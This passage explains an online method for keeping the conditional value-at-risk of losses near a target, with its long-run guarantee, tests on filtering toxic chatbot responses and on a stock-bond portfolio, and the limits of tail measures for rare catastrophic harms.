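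1. Compute ℓ = c + max(L − c, 0)/(1−β), which is the formula for CVaR with c in place of t.
2. Change λ by η(ℓ − α), where η is a fixed step size and a larger λ is again more cautious.
3. Set c to the value that would have made the total of ℓ over all past rounds smallest, with a pull towards the middle of the loss range to prevent sudden jumps.

With β = 0.85, α = 0.1, η = 0.05 and c = 0.05, a harmless answer gives ℓ = 0.05 and lowers λ by 0.0025. An answer with a loss of 0.8 gives ℓ = 5.05 and raises λ by about 0.25. Undoing that increase takes 99 harmless answers if c stays the same.

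The changes in λ add up to η times the total of ℓ − α. If ℓ stayed above α on average, λ would rise until the system reached its safe setting, where losses are as small as possible and both c and ℓ fall. This keeps the average of ℓ close to or below α. Chen and colleagues also prove that the average of ℓ cannot be much lower than the CVaR of the losses that occurred. Together, these facts give, for any sequence of T bounded losses,

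CVaR of the T losses ≤ α + C/√T.

This long-run guarantee applies to a record of past losses and is not probabilistic. It does not limit the expected loss on the next case. Comparable methods for the mean have a gap that shrinks at a rate of 1/T.

The constant C can be large. For losses between 0 and 1, β = 0.85 and η = 0.05, the CVaR can exceed the target by up to about 0.17 after 10,000 rounds and 0.015 after a million under the paper's formulas. At β = 0.99, the bound on the excess is above 1 even after a million rounds, which guarantees nothing because the losses never exceed 1. These are worst-case figures, and the method did much better in the tests.

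One test filtered responses from Llama 3.2-3B, again with Detoxify in place of human raters. The target CVaR was 0.1. The mix of responses either stayed the same, grew steadily more toxic, or grew more toxic with sudden jumps. After a burn-in of 100 rounds, the CVaR moved towards the target and settled near it in all three settings, though more slowly when the mix changed. The 2025 method chose a fixed threshold from the first 1,000 samples, which filtered too much and kept the CVaR far below the target.

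The other test divided money between American shares and government bonds from 1991 to 2025. The target was an average loss of at most 1% on the worst 15% of days. The method held fewer shares during crises, and the CVaR over the previous 180 days stayed near 1%, with moderate rises around 2008 and after 2020. The comparison with a fixed allocation is less clear because, for 1991–2001, the main text describes the fixed allocation as too cautious, while the appendix reports that its CVaR eventually exceeded the target.

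The theorem also assumes that a setting with the smallest possible loss is always available. Refusing to answer meets this condition for toxicity, but holding only bonds does not, because bonds can lose money too. They do so rarely enough that this probably mattered little here.

### Tail limits for catastrophes

CVaR is still an average over the tail, so it can hide the most extreme cases. The uneven chatbot has a 99% CVaR of 0.6, and so does a chatbot that scores 1 on 0.6% of its answers and 0 on the rest. If one answer in a million from the uneven chatbot changed from harmless to a score of 1, its 99% CVaR would rise by less than 0.0001.

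Moving the level closer to 100% makes such an answer count, but requires more data. For a loss bound of 1, a limit of 0.1 on the average over the worst millionth of cases requires about ten million clean calibration cases. If a fraud can cost the company that pays invoices a million euros, a limit of 100 euros on the 99% CVaR requires 999,999 clean payments, the same number as a limit of one euro on the mean. By the same argument as for the mean, no rule that works for all exchangeable data can need fewer.

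The online method avoids this requirement only because its guarantee is weaker. It becomes more conservative after a loss, which is too late if the harm is irreversible. One disaster also has little effect on the CVaR, its measure of success. Over 10,000 rounds at β = 0.85, the CVaR averages the worst 1,500 losses, so a single loss of 1 raises it by at most 0.0007.

Tail limits are more practical for harms that can be observed repeatedly. If one answer in 200 is seriously harmful, a sample of 6,000 contains about 30 such answers, and a limit on the 99% CVaR restricts how common and severe they can be. For a one-in-a-million disaster, the company has to restrict the possible damage instead, for instance by capping the size of each payment.
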